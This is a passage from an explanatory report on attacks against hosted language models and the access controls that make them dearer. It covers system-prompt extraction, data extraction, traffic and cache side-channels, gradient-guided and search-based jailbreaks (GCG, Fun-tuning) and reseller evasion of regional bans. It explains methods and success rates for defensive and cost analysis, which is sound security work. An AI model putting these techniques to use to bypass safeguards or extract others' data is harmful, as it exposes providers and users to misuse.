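An owner can estimate *b*, the measure of how many requests extraction takes, without running any attacks. The estimate uses each correct token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens. If the correct token is ranked third, at least two others are at least as likely, so no choice of temperature or cut-off can raise its probability above one third. The limit for a token of rank r is 1/r, and the limit for a passage is the product of its tokens' limits.

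For example, suppose the correct token is ranked first 45 times, second three times and fourth twice in a 50-token passage. The best possible chance of extracting the passage in one attempt is 1/(2³ × 4²), or 1 in 128, which gives *b* = 7. The owner can find all the ranks in a document with one pass through the model. An attacker wouldn't know the ranks and couldn't normally choose a new cut-off for every token, so extraction would usually take more attempts than estimated.

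Hiding logprobs doesn't protect a passage if the model ranks every correct token first, because greedy decoding then produces the passage at the first attempt. This is consistent with the book experiments, where the researchers set the temperature to zero and had no logprobs.

Settings matter more for passages the model has partly memorised. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues limited the model to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, only about 1.5% were extractable, because the others contained at least one token outside the top 40. A provider that sets this limit itself can therefore prevent some passages from being extracted, but customers lose some control over how varied the answers are.

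Combining measures worked best. About 20% of passages in a collection of books were extractable from the original Llama model. This fell to 0.4% for a version trained to follow instructions and avoid verbatim copying, and to 0.03% when the token probabilities available through the API were also limited.

The 20% includes passages that take up to 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which would cost up to $6 million at 0.14 cents each, so it is less alarming than it sounds. An owner should base the threshold on a plausible attacker's budget. Someone with $1,000 can afford about 700,000 attempts, so passages with *b* below about 19 deserve attention first. The experiments used open models, so an owner would need to repeat the calculation on the model it hosts.

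### System prompts

A system prompt may contain months of small corrections to an app's behaviour, so a rival could save some work by copying it, though usually not much. The main prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was 6,973 tokens long, or roughly 5,000 words. If a rival's engineer could write something comparable in a week, copying the prompt would save about $5,000 at the salary assumed earlier.

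Someone looking for a jailbreak may value the system prompt more. If it allows detailed answers about hacking for authorised security tests, the attacker knows to claim to be running one. Journalists may want to know whether a company has told its model to favour a political view.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*Just Ask*, 2026) built an AI agent that tries to obtain system prompts through conversation. It has 28 tactics, half for single messages and half for longer exchanges. It learns which to use on each target by favouring tactics that have worked before while also trying those it has used less. The researchers gave it 20 attempts on each of 41 models and report that it succeeded on all of them. Claude Code disclosed its main prompt when they simply asked for it.

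That success rate greatly overstates how much of the prompts was recovered. The researchers usually didn't have the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced answers with similar meanings. They judged that only one model, Grok, gave the actual wording of its prompt. Another 29% of the models gave detailed rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general advice about being helpful and harmless.

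Consistency is weak evidence that an extracted system prompt is real, because a model can make up the same answer repeatedly. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Some models may have had no hidden system prompt. The team reached them through an API, where customers normally supply their own instructions, and 29 were open models or modified versions of them. A model without a system prompt could still describe how it was trained to behave, in much the same way each time.

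Comparisons with known prompts are more convincing. Zheng and colleagues measured similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. The prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the one published by its developer, xAI, and a secondary prompt they extracted from Claude Code scored 0.94 against a copy recovered from the software. Their result for OpenAI's Codex command-line tool was only 0.67. These scores need a baseline, since many system prompts contain similar advice. A tester could create one by having someone write a typical prompt without seeing the target, then scoring it the same way.

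An attacker probably doesn't need a learning agent for most targets. With three attempts each, an older collection of ready-made requests scored 0.95 on DeepSeek V3, while the agent scored 0.75. On GPT-4o, which is more resistant, the agent scored only slightly higher than the collection, 0.73 to 0.70.

The researchers also tested defences on four models, using prompts they had written themselves. Telling the model not to reveal its prompt reduced the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68, although for Claude Opus 4.5 the similarity rose slightly. Describing the attacks in detail so that the model could recognise them reduced the average to 0.59. Neither defence is strong enough to protect a password. Developers should assume that customers can learn the gist of an app's instructions, and should keep credentials and other customers' data out of them.

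A developer who wants to know whether someone has obtained a prompt's exact wording can include a random phrase in it. The phrase would be almost impossible to guess, unlike general advice about being helpful.

### Reading topics from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words that travel between a customer and a provider, but it normally adds a fixed amount to their length:

encrypted size = original size + constant

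Many services send each token as soon as the model generates it, so that the customer can start reading. If each token were sent with 100 extra bytes, the tokens "Yes", "," and " it" would travel as pieces of 103, 101 and 103 bytes. Anyone who can see the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or another person on the same Wi-Fi network, can record the sizes of these pieces and the time between them.

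*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this was enough to identify the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to use packet sizes and timings to tell the two groups apart, and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

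Their main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100%. They write that scores exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their table shows only 13 at 98% or more. The other four of the 17 scored at least 97%, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. Conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were harder to classify, with scores of 71% to 84%.

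The paper also projects that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, the attack on 17 of the models would catch at least a fifth of the relevant conversations with perfect precision. This result needs more caution because, as the paper acknowledges, it is an extrapolation.

The test appears to have included about 2,340 unrelated questions, because with that many, a single false alarm would produce the 10.5% precision that several models show when the classifier catches half of the relevant conversations. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 2,340 questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 780. At that rate, an observer monitoring 10,000 unrelated conversations and one relevant one would get about 13 false alarms and have only a one-in-five chance of catching the relevant one. Precision would then be under 2%.

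A state looking for people to watch more closely might still accept that, especially if it could observe the same person many times. It would be poor grounds for an arrest. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew which model each person was using and looked for one topic in single questions. But more training data improved the results, and longer conversations might reveal more.

At the prices assumed earlier, 21,716 short exchanges with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens each would cost the attacker about $140. Access to the victim's traffic is much harder to get, so this attack suits governments and network operators. A rival developer would learn almost nothing useful from it.

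Providers can add text of random length to each piece, send several tokens together, or insert dummy packets. The table shows how each defense affects the attack's score. All three tests used GPT-4o mini. The padding test accessed it through Microsoft, and the other two through OpenAI.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more traffic |
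| Five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in larger steps |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some other providers declined to act or didn't reply. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk for now, but they work for Microsoft, and the attack's score of 92.9% with padding is still high. Sending more tokens at a time worked better on most of the other models they tried.

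Padding was already a known remedy. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, 2024) had described an attack that uses packet sizes to work out the length of each token, then uses a language model to guess sentences that fit those lengths. The attack aims to recover the answer itself, which would be worth more to an eavesdropper than the topic. Cloudflare, a network company, responded by adding random padding to its AI services.

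### Response times and shared caches

Padding does not hide how long an answer takes to generate. Longer answers take more time, so the total time can reveal something about the content. If a translation service produces more tokens in one language than in another, an observer may be able to guess the language. Some servers also use a small model to draft several tokens at once and the main model to check them. Predictable text then arrives faster, so changes in speed give an observer further clues about the content.

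Shared caches allow a more direct attack, which requires an account on the service but no access to the victim's network. To save computation, a server may store its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure the delay before the answer. A short delay suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

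Suppose an attacker knows that a clinic's prompts follow a standard form and wants to learn a patient's diagnosis. They can send the form with each of 50 likely diagnoses and see which one gets the fastest response. Guessing a whole free-form letter would take far too many attempts, so the attack works best on text with only a few unknown details. The attacker's requests also have to reach the same cache before it discards the entry, and other traffic can blur the timings. Some caches also match prompts with similar meanings, so the attacker doesn't need the exact words there.

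The leak benefits people with an interest in a particular customer, such as a business rival, an investigator or a blackmailer. A provider can stop the leak between customers by giving each its own cache, but it then has to repeat work whenever two customers send the same text. To check an endpoint, an operator can send a long, unusual prompt from one account, repeat it from a second account, and compare the second account's delay with that for a new prompt of the same length. One fast response may be chance, so the test needs repeating many times.

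## Gradient-based attacks when the gradients are out of reach

Some attackers want to make a model misbehave rather than take anything from it. They look for an input that causes this, such as a picture the model mislabels or a prompt that gets an answer it would normally refuse. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples, and anyone who holds the weights can use gradients to search for them. A customer of a hosted model needs a substitute for its gradients, and can compute gradients on a surrogate model, estimate the hosted model's gradients from scores that the endpoint returns, or use the error figures that a fine-tuning API reports.

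### What a gradient gives an attacker

Suppose a spam filter calculates a score from three inputs and blocks any message that scores above zero:

score = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

A message with inputs x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.4 scores 0.3, so the filter blocks it. The gradient, which is how fast the score rises with each input, is (3, −2, 0.5). If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the score falls most if they lower x₁ and x₃ and raise x₂. It then drops by 0.55 to −0.25, and the message gets through. An attacker who had to guess which inputs to raise and which to lower would succeed with only two of the eight combinations.

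The advantage of following the gradient grows with the number of inputs. A 299-by-299-pixel colour image has 268,203 inputs. If every input mattered equally, a change that followed the gradient would move the score about 518 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, because the random effects would mostly cancel. The attacker can therefore move the score with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. In a neural network the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker takes a small step, computes the gradient again and repeats.

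### Why text is harder than images

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but not a word. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows which small changes to those numbers would help the attack. But the attacker has to replace the token with another real one, whose numbers may be so different that the gradient no longer reliably predicts the effect.

Trying every option is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and there are about 10^90 possible suffixes.

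Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, dealt with this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. The search minimises

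L = −log p(agreeing opening | request, suffix)

At each step, the attacker uses the gradient to pick 256 promising replacements for each of the 20 positions. The attacker then chooses 512 of these replacements at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and keeps the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps, the attacker has tested 256,000 suffixes.

The researchers used GCG to optimise one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. An older method, which differs mainly in choosing in advance which one position to change at each step, matched GCG on Vicuna but worked on only 35% of the requests with Llama. GCG also made Vicuna output an exact string of the attacker's choice in 88% of cases, and Llama in 57%.

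### Attacking a surrogate and hoping the result transfers

GCG needs the weights, but an attacker can run it on an open model and send the finished suffix to a hosted one. Zou and colleagues tested this on 388 harmful requests, using suffixes optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Hosted model | No suffix | Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
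|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

In the last column, the attacker gets up to four attempts per request. The PaLM-2 results also favor the attacker, because the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. All five models are long out of date, but the differences between them help show when transfer works.

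Adversarial suffixes optimized on Vicuna may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In another test, suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred best on average to a group of hosted models. A rival that has already distilled a model may therefore have a good surrogate for attacking it.

Too much optimisation can make transfer worse. In one run, success on the hosted models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, as the suffix overfitted to the surrogates. The attacker can't see this from the surrogates, so they have to send some requests to the target to decide when to stop.

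Attacks are most likely to transfer when the target and the surrogate share an open-weight base. When a company fine-tunes a public model, an attacker can get the weights of a closely related model. *One Leak Away* (2025) argues that this makes the fine-tuned model easier to jailbreak, and proposes an attack that optimises directly for transfer instead of only for success on the base model.

Attacks don't always transfer between models that share a base. *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between base models and versions adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. But that adaptation was a defence against suffix attacks, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would protect a model.

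A much weaker surrogate is a poor choice. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised suffixes on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, where GCG succeeded 99% of the time. When they tried the suffixes on a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the attack worked on 15% of requests, and further optimisation stopped helping after the first few steps. One passage of the paper names a different, larger surrogate, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain.

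Transfer also suits only attackers who will accept any compliant answer. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) found that suffixes from a surrogate model never produced an exact required string on any of the four targets tested, even when the surrogate and target were both versions of Vicuna.

Prompts in ordinary language may transfer better than gradient-made suffixes. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes conversations that a program evolved against an open model without using gradients. Of 40 such attacks, 28 worked on GPT-5 by the main standard, a score of at least 4 out of 5 from a language model judge. Only seven got the top score. A likely reason for better transfer is that different models learn to respond to ordinary language in similar ways, while a string of odd tokens exploits details of one model's weights. Studies of the two kinds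 of attack used different tests and targets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker can measure the target's own gradient if the endpoint returns scores. In the spam filter example, raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.6, and lowering it to 0.4 gives a score of zero. Dividing the change in score, 0.6, by the change in x₁, 0.2, gives 3, the first number in the gradient. This method, called finite differences, takes two requests per input. The filter needs six requests, but the image described earlier would need 536,406 for a single gradient, and the attacker needs a new gradient at every step.

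*ZOO* (2017) showed that an attack using gradients estimated from a model's output scores could nearly match a leading white-box attack on image classifiers, although it took more iterations. It also beat an attack that relied on a substitute model, because its adversarial examples didn't have to transfer from one model to another.

*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) reduced the number of requests by changing all the inputs at once in random directions. If f is the score, u a random direction and σ a small distance, the estimate is the average of

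u × (f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)) / 2σ

The table applies this to the spam filter.

| Direction u | Measured slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 5.5 | (5.5, −5.5, 5.5) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 4.5 | (4.5, −4.5, −4.5) |
| Average | | (3, −2, 0.5) |

This saves nothing with only three inputs, since four directions take eight requests. It saves requests when there are many inputs, because the attacker needs only a direction that helps, not the whole gradient. For the image, 50 random directions take 100 requests. A step along the resulting estimate makes about 1.4% as much progress as a step of the same length along the true gradient, but the estimate takes less than 0.02% as many requests. Each request therefore achieves about 73 times as much, provided that the score changes roughly linearly over such short distances.

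Hayase and colleagues say that attacks of this general type can make an image classifier give almost any wrong label the attacker chooses after a few thousand queries. If each query costs a tenth of a cent, 3,000 queries would cost $3.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can use the random search described earlier instead of estimating a gradient, and many attacks do, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes. Some of these searches need far fewer requests than gradient estimation. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reduces the number of requests further by starting the search from images that already fool a surrogate.

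### Scores from a language model

For text, the useful score is the probability that the model will write what the attacker wants. Hayase and colleagues used this score to attack a version of GPT-3.5. At each step of their search, they made 8,192 random single-token changes to the best prompt so far, ranked the results with a small open model, Mistral 7B, and sent only the top 32 to OpenAI. Mistral 7B was good enough for making this shortlist, although suffixes optimised on it would probably have transferred badly because it had no training in refusing harmful requests.

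The attack searched for prompts that would make GPT-3.5 output each of 574 harmful strings exactly. It succeeded on 79.6% of them for at most 10 cents each and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents, and the whole experiment cost $80. However, the starting prompt alone produced 28% of the strings, before any search. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings of up to 20 tokens, but the rate dropped sharply for longer ones.

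The team also found a way to work without the open model, though it takes moderately more requests. They argue that the gradient is only a weak signal for text anyway, which is why GCG has to test so many candidates. Searches of this kind have also succeeded against separate safety classifiers.

The attack depended on API settings that OpenAI has since restricted. Until about September 2023, OpenAI returned logprobs for the tokens in a prompt, so one request could score a whole target string. After that, the researchers had to combine logit bias with the top five logprobs and score the string token by token. The March 2024 change described earlier left only the slower binary search. If that took ten times as many requests, the $80 experiment would cost about $800, or $1.39 per string. An attacker might still pay that for one valuable string, but it would be a poor way to look for ordinary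 jailbreaks.

### Reading the training loss from a fine-tuning API

A fine-tuning API can reveal similar information even if the ordinary endpoint returns only text. It normally reports the training loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the answers in the customer's examples. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) realised in *Fun-tuning* that an attacker could use this number to compare prompts.

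The researchers set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so low that training barely changed the model. They then uploaded 1,000 versions of a prompt injection, each paired with the answer they wanted, and looked for the version with the lowest loss. Google's Gemini API shuffled the examples, so the losses came back in a different order. But it used the same shuffle for every upload of the same size, and the researchers could work out most of it beforehand. The reported loss also included an unknown amount that varied with the prompt, so the ranking was noisy but still much better than chance.

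Each attack ran for 45 rounds. Each round used one upload to choose which position in the prompt to change and another to choose the new token, so an attack took 90 fine-tuning jobs. The researchers tested 40 injections from a public collection.

| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Success with random token changes | 61.3% | 43.8% |
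| Success with changes guided by the loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Time per injection, guided by the loss | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| Fees per injection | 18 cents | 2 cents |

Random changes took only 15 minutes per injection and produced nearly half of the improvement, partly because the researchers counted the best result from all rounds, which gave the random changes many chances to succeed. Using the loss added about 21 percentage points for both models, which is good evidence that it helped, but it took 60 to 240 times as long.

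The fees were low because Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time. If each version of the prompt had 300 tokens, the 90 jobs would process 27 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $135 per injection.

The finished injections often worked on other Gemini models. Those optimised on 1.0 Pro succeeded 56% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 86.5% on the newer 2.0 Flash. But randomly changed injections succeeded 82.5% of the time on 2.0 Flash, so using the loss to guide the changes added little there.

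Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. By early April 2025, Google had raised the minimum learning rate and required batches of at least four examples, so that a reported loss no longer corresponded to a single prompt. OpenAI had started enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers had reported anything to it. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Gemini, so it isn't certain that it would have worked on OpenAI's models.

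The researchers object that such limits also hurt honest developers, who sometimes need low learning rates or small batches. This is a fair objection to the batch limit. But honest customers have no use for a learning rate so low that training changes nothing, so a provider can forbid it without really hurting them.

### When the endpoint returns only a label or text

A classifier that returns only its top label reveals much less, since most small changes to an image leave the label the same. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gets around this by estimating a score from labels. The attacker sends many slightly altered copies of an image and uses the fraction that get the desired label as the score. If 60 of 100 copies do, the score is 0.60, with a typical error of about five percentage points. That precision takes 100 requests, compared with one request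 to an endpoint that returns scores. A method that needs fewer requests starts with an image that already has the desired label and moves it gradually towards the original picture, checking that the label stays the same.

*LBA* (2026) attacks text in the same setting and is designed to change a classifier's label with few, small edits to the wording. On 500 film and business reviews, it produced better altered texts than three older attacks against all three language models tested. Its results kept improving with a larger query budget.

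A chatbot's refusal is even less informative, because it may read the same whether or not the model nearly complied. Attackers who receive only text therefore tend to use another language model to judge the replies and suggest improvements, which requires no gradients.

### Comparison with attacks that use no gradients

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend working with text directly. However, they tried GCG, a gradient-based attack, on only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that gradients do worse. The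 reinforcement learning attack was also scored partly on the target's token probabilities, which a text-only endpoint would not provide.

Their search attack is closer to what an ordinary customer could do. One language model writes variations of a prompt injection, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the first then tries to improve on the better ones. With no added defence, the attack succeeded in every test against Gemini 2.5 Pro, after a median of 13 queries, and in 75% of tests against GPT-5 Mini, after a median of 58. The medians exclude failures, which used up to 800 queries. Running GCG's 256,000 tests through an API would cost far more, about $102 with 100 input tokens per test at the $4 per million tokens assumed earlier, and would work only if the endpoint returned the necessary scores.

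Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where people and the search attack faced the same task, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the search tried once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A good automated search therefore seems to be about as effective as a skilled person, though less effective than a large group.

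Rewording requests by hand was already effective in 2023. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed to get some requests past GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each, and nearly all of them then worked.

None of these tests gave the attackers equal budgets, and Nasr's team deliberately set no limit on computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues did compare the computing used by different attacks, including a smaller version of GCG (128 candidates per step), a language model that rewrites prompts, and a set of ready-made templates that disguise the request. The table shows the average computing per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, when half the requests had succeeded.

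| Target | GCG | Rewriting by a language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG falls further behind on larger models because every step runs the target on all 128 candidates. The table shows that an early success with GCG takes a lot of compute, but not how often GCG would eventually succeed, because the researchers stopped each attack after ten steps and GCG normally takes 500.

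Computing costs alone would deter few attackers. Running GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, and the other two attacks took an hour or less. At $2 an hour, that is 3 to 10 cents per request for GCG and at most a cent for the others. GCG's need for the model's weights is a much bigger obstacle, because the other two attacks need only its text answers.

Attacks without gradients can fail too. Labunets and colleagues cite a Google test that used an evolutionary search, with internal access and 15 million queries, to look for text that would make Gemini 1.5 Flash disclose sensitive information in many different situations. The search succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time. Finding one text that works across many situations is much harder than adapting an attack to each one.

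Newer methods may reduce the number of queries further. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a model to make small changes to a text that cause the target to give wrong answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it cut the target's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. With models that write their own answers, it beat a strong optimisation method in four of six settings. These tests measured wrong answers, not bypassed refusals, so they don't show that jailbreaks now take equally few queries.

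### When gradients still pay

Most people looking for a jailbreak should start with readable prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that real attackers avoid gradients. The main exceptions are attacks on images, attacks that need an exact output, and attacks that someone can prepare once and reuse.

With images, an attacker who has a good surrogate model or can get scores can follow a gradient in small steps. This applies to both image classifiers and language models that accept images.

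An exact output matters when a program acts on what the model writes, such as a command to make a payment. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, an effective jailbreaking method, to elicit exact strings, but it got Vicuna-7B to produce at most one of the 574 strings. Their own search, guided by token probabilities, got the model to produce 79% of them.

An attacker who optimises a suffix on 25 requests and then uses it on thousands spends almost nothing on the search per use, and could sell the suffix to others. But providers can easily block a fixed string once they notice it, so this works best for someone who can use the suffix many times in a short period.

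Gradients may also become more useful as developers train models to resist ordinary jailbreaks. In Ehghaghi's tests, extra safety training on Qwen3 reduced the success of prompts rewritten by a language model from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The researchers think this is because the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which are unlike the token sequences that GCG finds. Templates still succeeded 83% of the time and cost less, so an attacker would have had no reason to switch to GCG. But the model's owner has the weights needed to run GCG and should include it in testing, because tests with readable prompts alone would have missed the increase in GCG's success rate.

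## Choosing access controls and predicting how attackers respond

An owner can make most of these attacks more expensive by changing the access controls, which are the rules for who may use an endpoint, how much they may use it, which settings it accepts and what it returns. But an attacker usually has several ways to get the same thing, and uses the cheapest one that is good enough. A control on that route can raise the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest route.

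Suppose a firm wants a set of programming examples as good as a hosted model's answers. It could collect them through its own fake accounts for $10,000, buy them through a reseller for $14,000, or pay programmers to write them for $40,000. The model's owner then makes fake accounts harder to create, which raises the cost of using them tenfold, to $100,000. The firm buys from the reseller instead, so its cost rises by only 40%.

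| What the owner makes ten times dearer | Own fake accounts | Reseller | Programmers | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $14,000 | $40,000 | Uses fake accounts for $10,000 |
| Fake accounts | $100,000 | $14,000 | $40,000 | Uses the reseller for $14,000 |
| The reseller | $10,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 | Uses fake accounts for $10,000 |
| Both | $100,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 | Hires programmers for $40,000 |

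Acting against the reseller alone doesn't raise the firm's cost, because the firm wasn't using it. Acting against both routes quadruples the cost and ends the copying, because the firm then hires the programmers, who don't need the model. An owner who tested each control separately would find that one adds $4,000 and the other adds nothing, although together they add $30,000. The owner doesn't need to make either route ten times more expensive, because once both cost more than $40,000, raising their cost further has no effect.

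A 40% rise in the price of the examples, from $10,000 to $14,000, would deter a firm that values them at $12,000 but would hardly affect one that values them at $100,000.

### When the simple argument fails

The example assumes that the routes have nothing in common, but many resellers also depend on fake accounts. If fake accounts made up $8,000 of the cost of each route, a tenfold increase in their price would raise the cost of the firm's own collection to $82,000 and the reseller's price to $86,000. The firm would then hire programmers. An owner should therefore look for things that several routes need, such as accounts, payment cards or a particular API setting.

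The next route may also yield less valuable data. Suppose the examples the firm collects itself would be worth $60,000 to it, for a gain of $50,000 after expenses. If the reseller sometimes substitutes a weaker model, its examples might be worth only $45,000, for a gain of $31,000. Closing the fake accounts would then reduce the firm's gain by $19,000, of which only $4,000 would come from higher expenses.

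Switching also takes time, and a copy loses value while the attacker looks for another route. In the earlier example of the rival firm, a month's delay cut the expected profit by $75,000.

Attackers also differ in skill. Someone who doesn't know a reliable reseller has to go straight from fake accounts to hiring programmers, so the same control quadruples their cost. Resellers reduce this difference by selling a skilled operator's access to anyone. Anthropic describes one account, created from a random email address shortly before use, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The work took about an hour, and the customer didn't need to know how to get around a regional ban.

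Finally, if a provider closes one route, attackers may switch to another that is harder to detect. A provider can study requests from fake accounts, trace them to a company and use them as evidence. If the company starts buying logs instead, the provider loses that information. A provider may sometimes do better to leave a route open and watch it while preparing to close several at once.

### What each control changes

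For each control, the table lists the attacks it makes more expensive, the route an attacker is likely to try next, and who else the control burdens.

| Control | Attacks it makes dearer | Likely next route | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding logprobs | Parameter recovery, membership tests, prompt searches guided by scores | Training on text answers; jailbreaks written or improved by another model | They can't measure the model's confidence or easily detect a changed model |
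| Volume limits | Bulk distillation, repeated attempts at jailbreaks or data extraction | More accounts, resellers, bought logs | Heavy users and people running agents have to stop or pay more |
| Identity checks | Creating many fake accounts | Hired people with real documents, stolen keys, types of account without checks | Loss of privacy; exclusion of people without accepted documents |
| Regional bans | Open purchase by companies in the banned countries | Proxies, shell companies, resellers | Ordinary users and scientists there lose access |
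| Hiding reasoning | Distillation of exact traces | Rebuilding traces from answers, or using an open model's traces | Customers can't check the reasoning they pay for |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Removing refusals, and attacks that read the training loss | Fine-tuning an open-weight model; ordinary prompt attacks | Developers lose settings they may need |
| Reserving the strongest models or functions for approved users | Copying or misusing those models and functions | The best generally available model, or a competitor's | Small firms and independent researchers may fail to qualify |

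Controls that apply to everyone are harder to get around than controls that depend on who the customer is. If an endpoint never returns logprobs, a reseller can't supply them, however many accounts it has. Identity checks, regional bans and approved access all leave somebody with the full service, so an attacker can impersonate that person, pay them or steal their key. For this reason, changing the API settings after the final-layer attack was more useful than checking who was using them would have been.

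A rule that applies to all users works only if it covers every way of reaching the model. According to Tom's Hardware, when OpenAI reported on the July campaign against its hidden reasoning, it had not yet given partner-hosted versions the same protections as its own products. An attacker who knew this would have tried those versions next.

Exceptions for old accounts cause a similar problem. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the messages that come before the model's encrypted reasoning. Attackers often change these messages to get the model to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic probably limited this restriction to new accounts to avoid breaking existing customers' software. But if older accounts can still change the messages, they are worth more than new ones to someone trying to copy the model, which gives criminals a reason to steal or sell them.

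### Volume limits and identity checks together

A limit on requests per account is weak when accounts are cheap. The number of accounts a copier needs is

accounts = total requests / (daily limit × days each account lasts)

Suppose a copier wants a million exchanges and the provider closes each account after a week. In this table, $4 is the price assumed earlier for a fake account, and $50 assumes that the copier has to pay somebody to pass an identity check.

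| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $4 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests | 143 | $572 | $7,150 |
| 100 requests | 1,429 | $5,716 | $71,450 |

Tightening the limit alone adds about $5,100 to the copier's bill, and checking identities alone adds about $6,600. Doing both adds about $70,900, which is more than the tokens' list price of $64,000. Here too, an owner who tested one control at a time would reject a good combination.

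Closing the copier's accounts sooner has the same effect as lowering the limit. If the provider closed each account after one day instead of seven, the copier would need seven times as many. Faster closures are better for honest customers than a lower limit, as long as the provider rarely closes the wrong accounts.

A strict limit is a burden for honest customers who use agents. If an agent sends 30 requests to complete a task, a limit of 100 a day allows only three tasks. A provider could start new accounts with a low limit and raise it as customers pay their bills or prove who they are. That would slow down a legitimate start-up in its first weeks, but it would also stop a copier from creating thousands of fully usable accounts overnight.

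Neither control affects someone who buys logs. A stolen key can also defeat both, because it already has its owner's limit and verified identity.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

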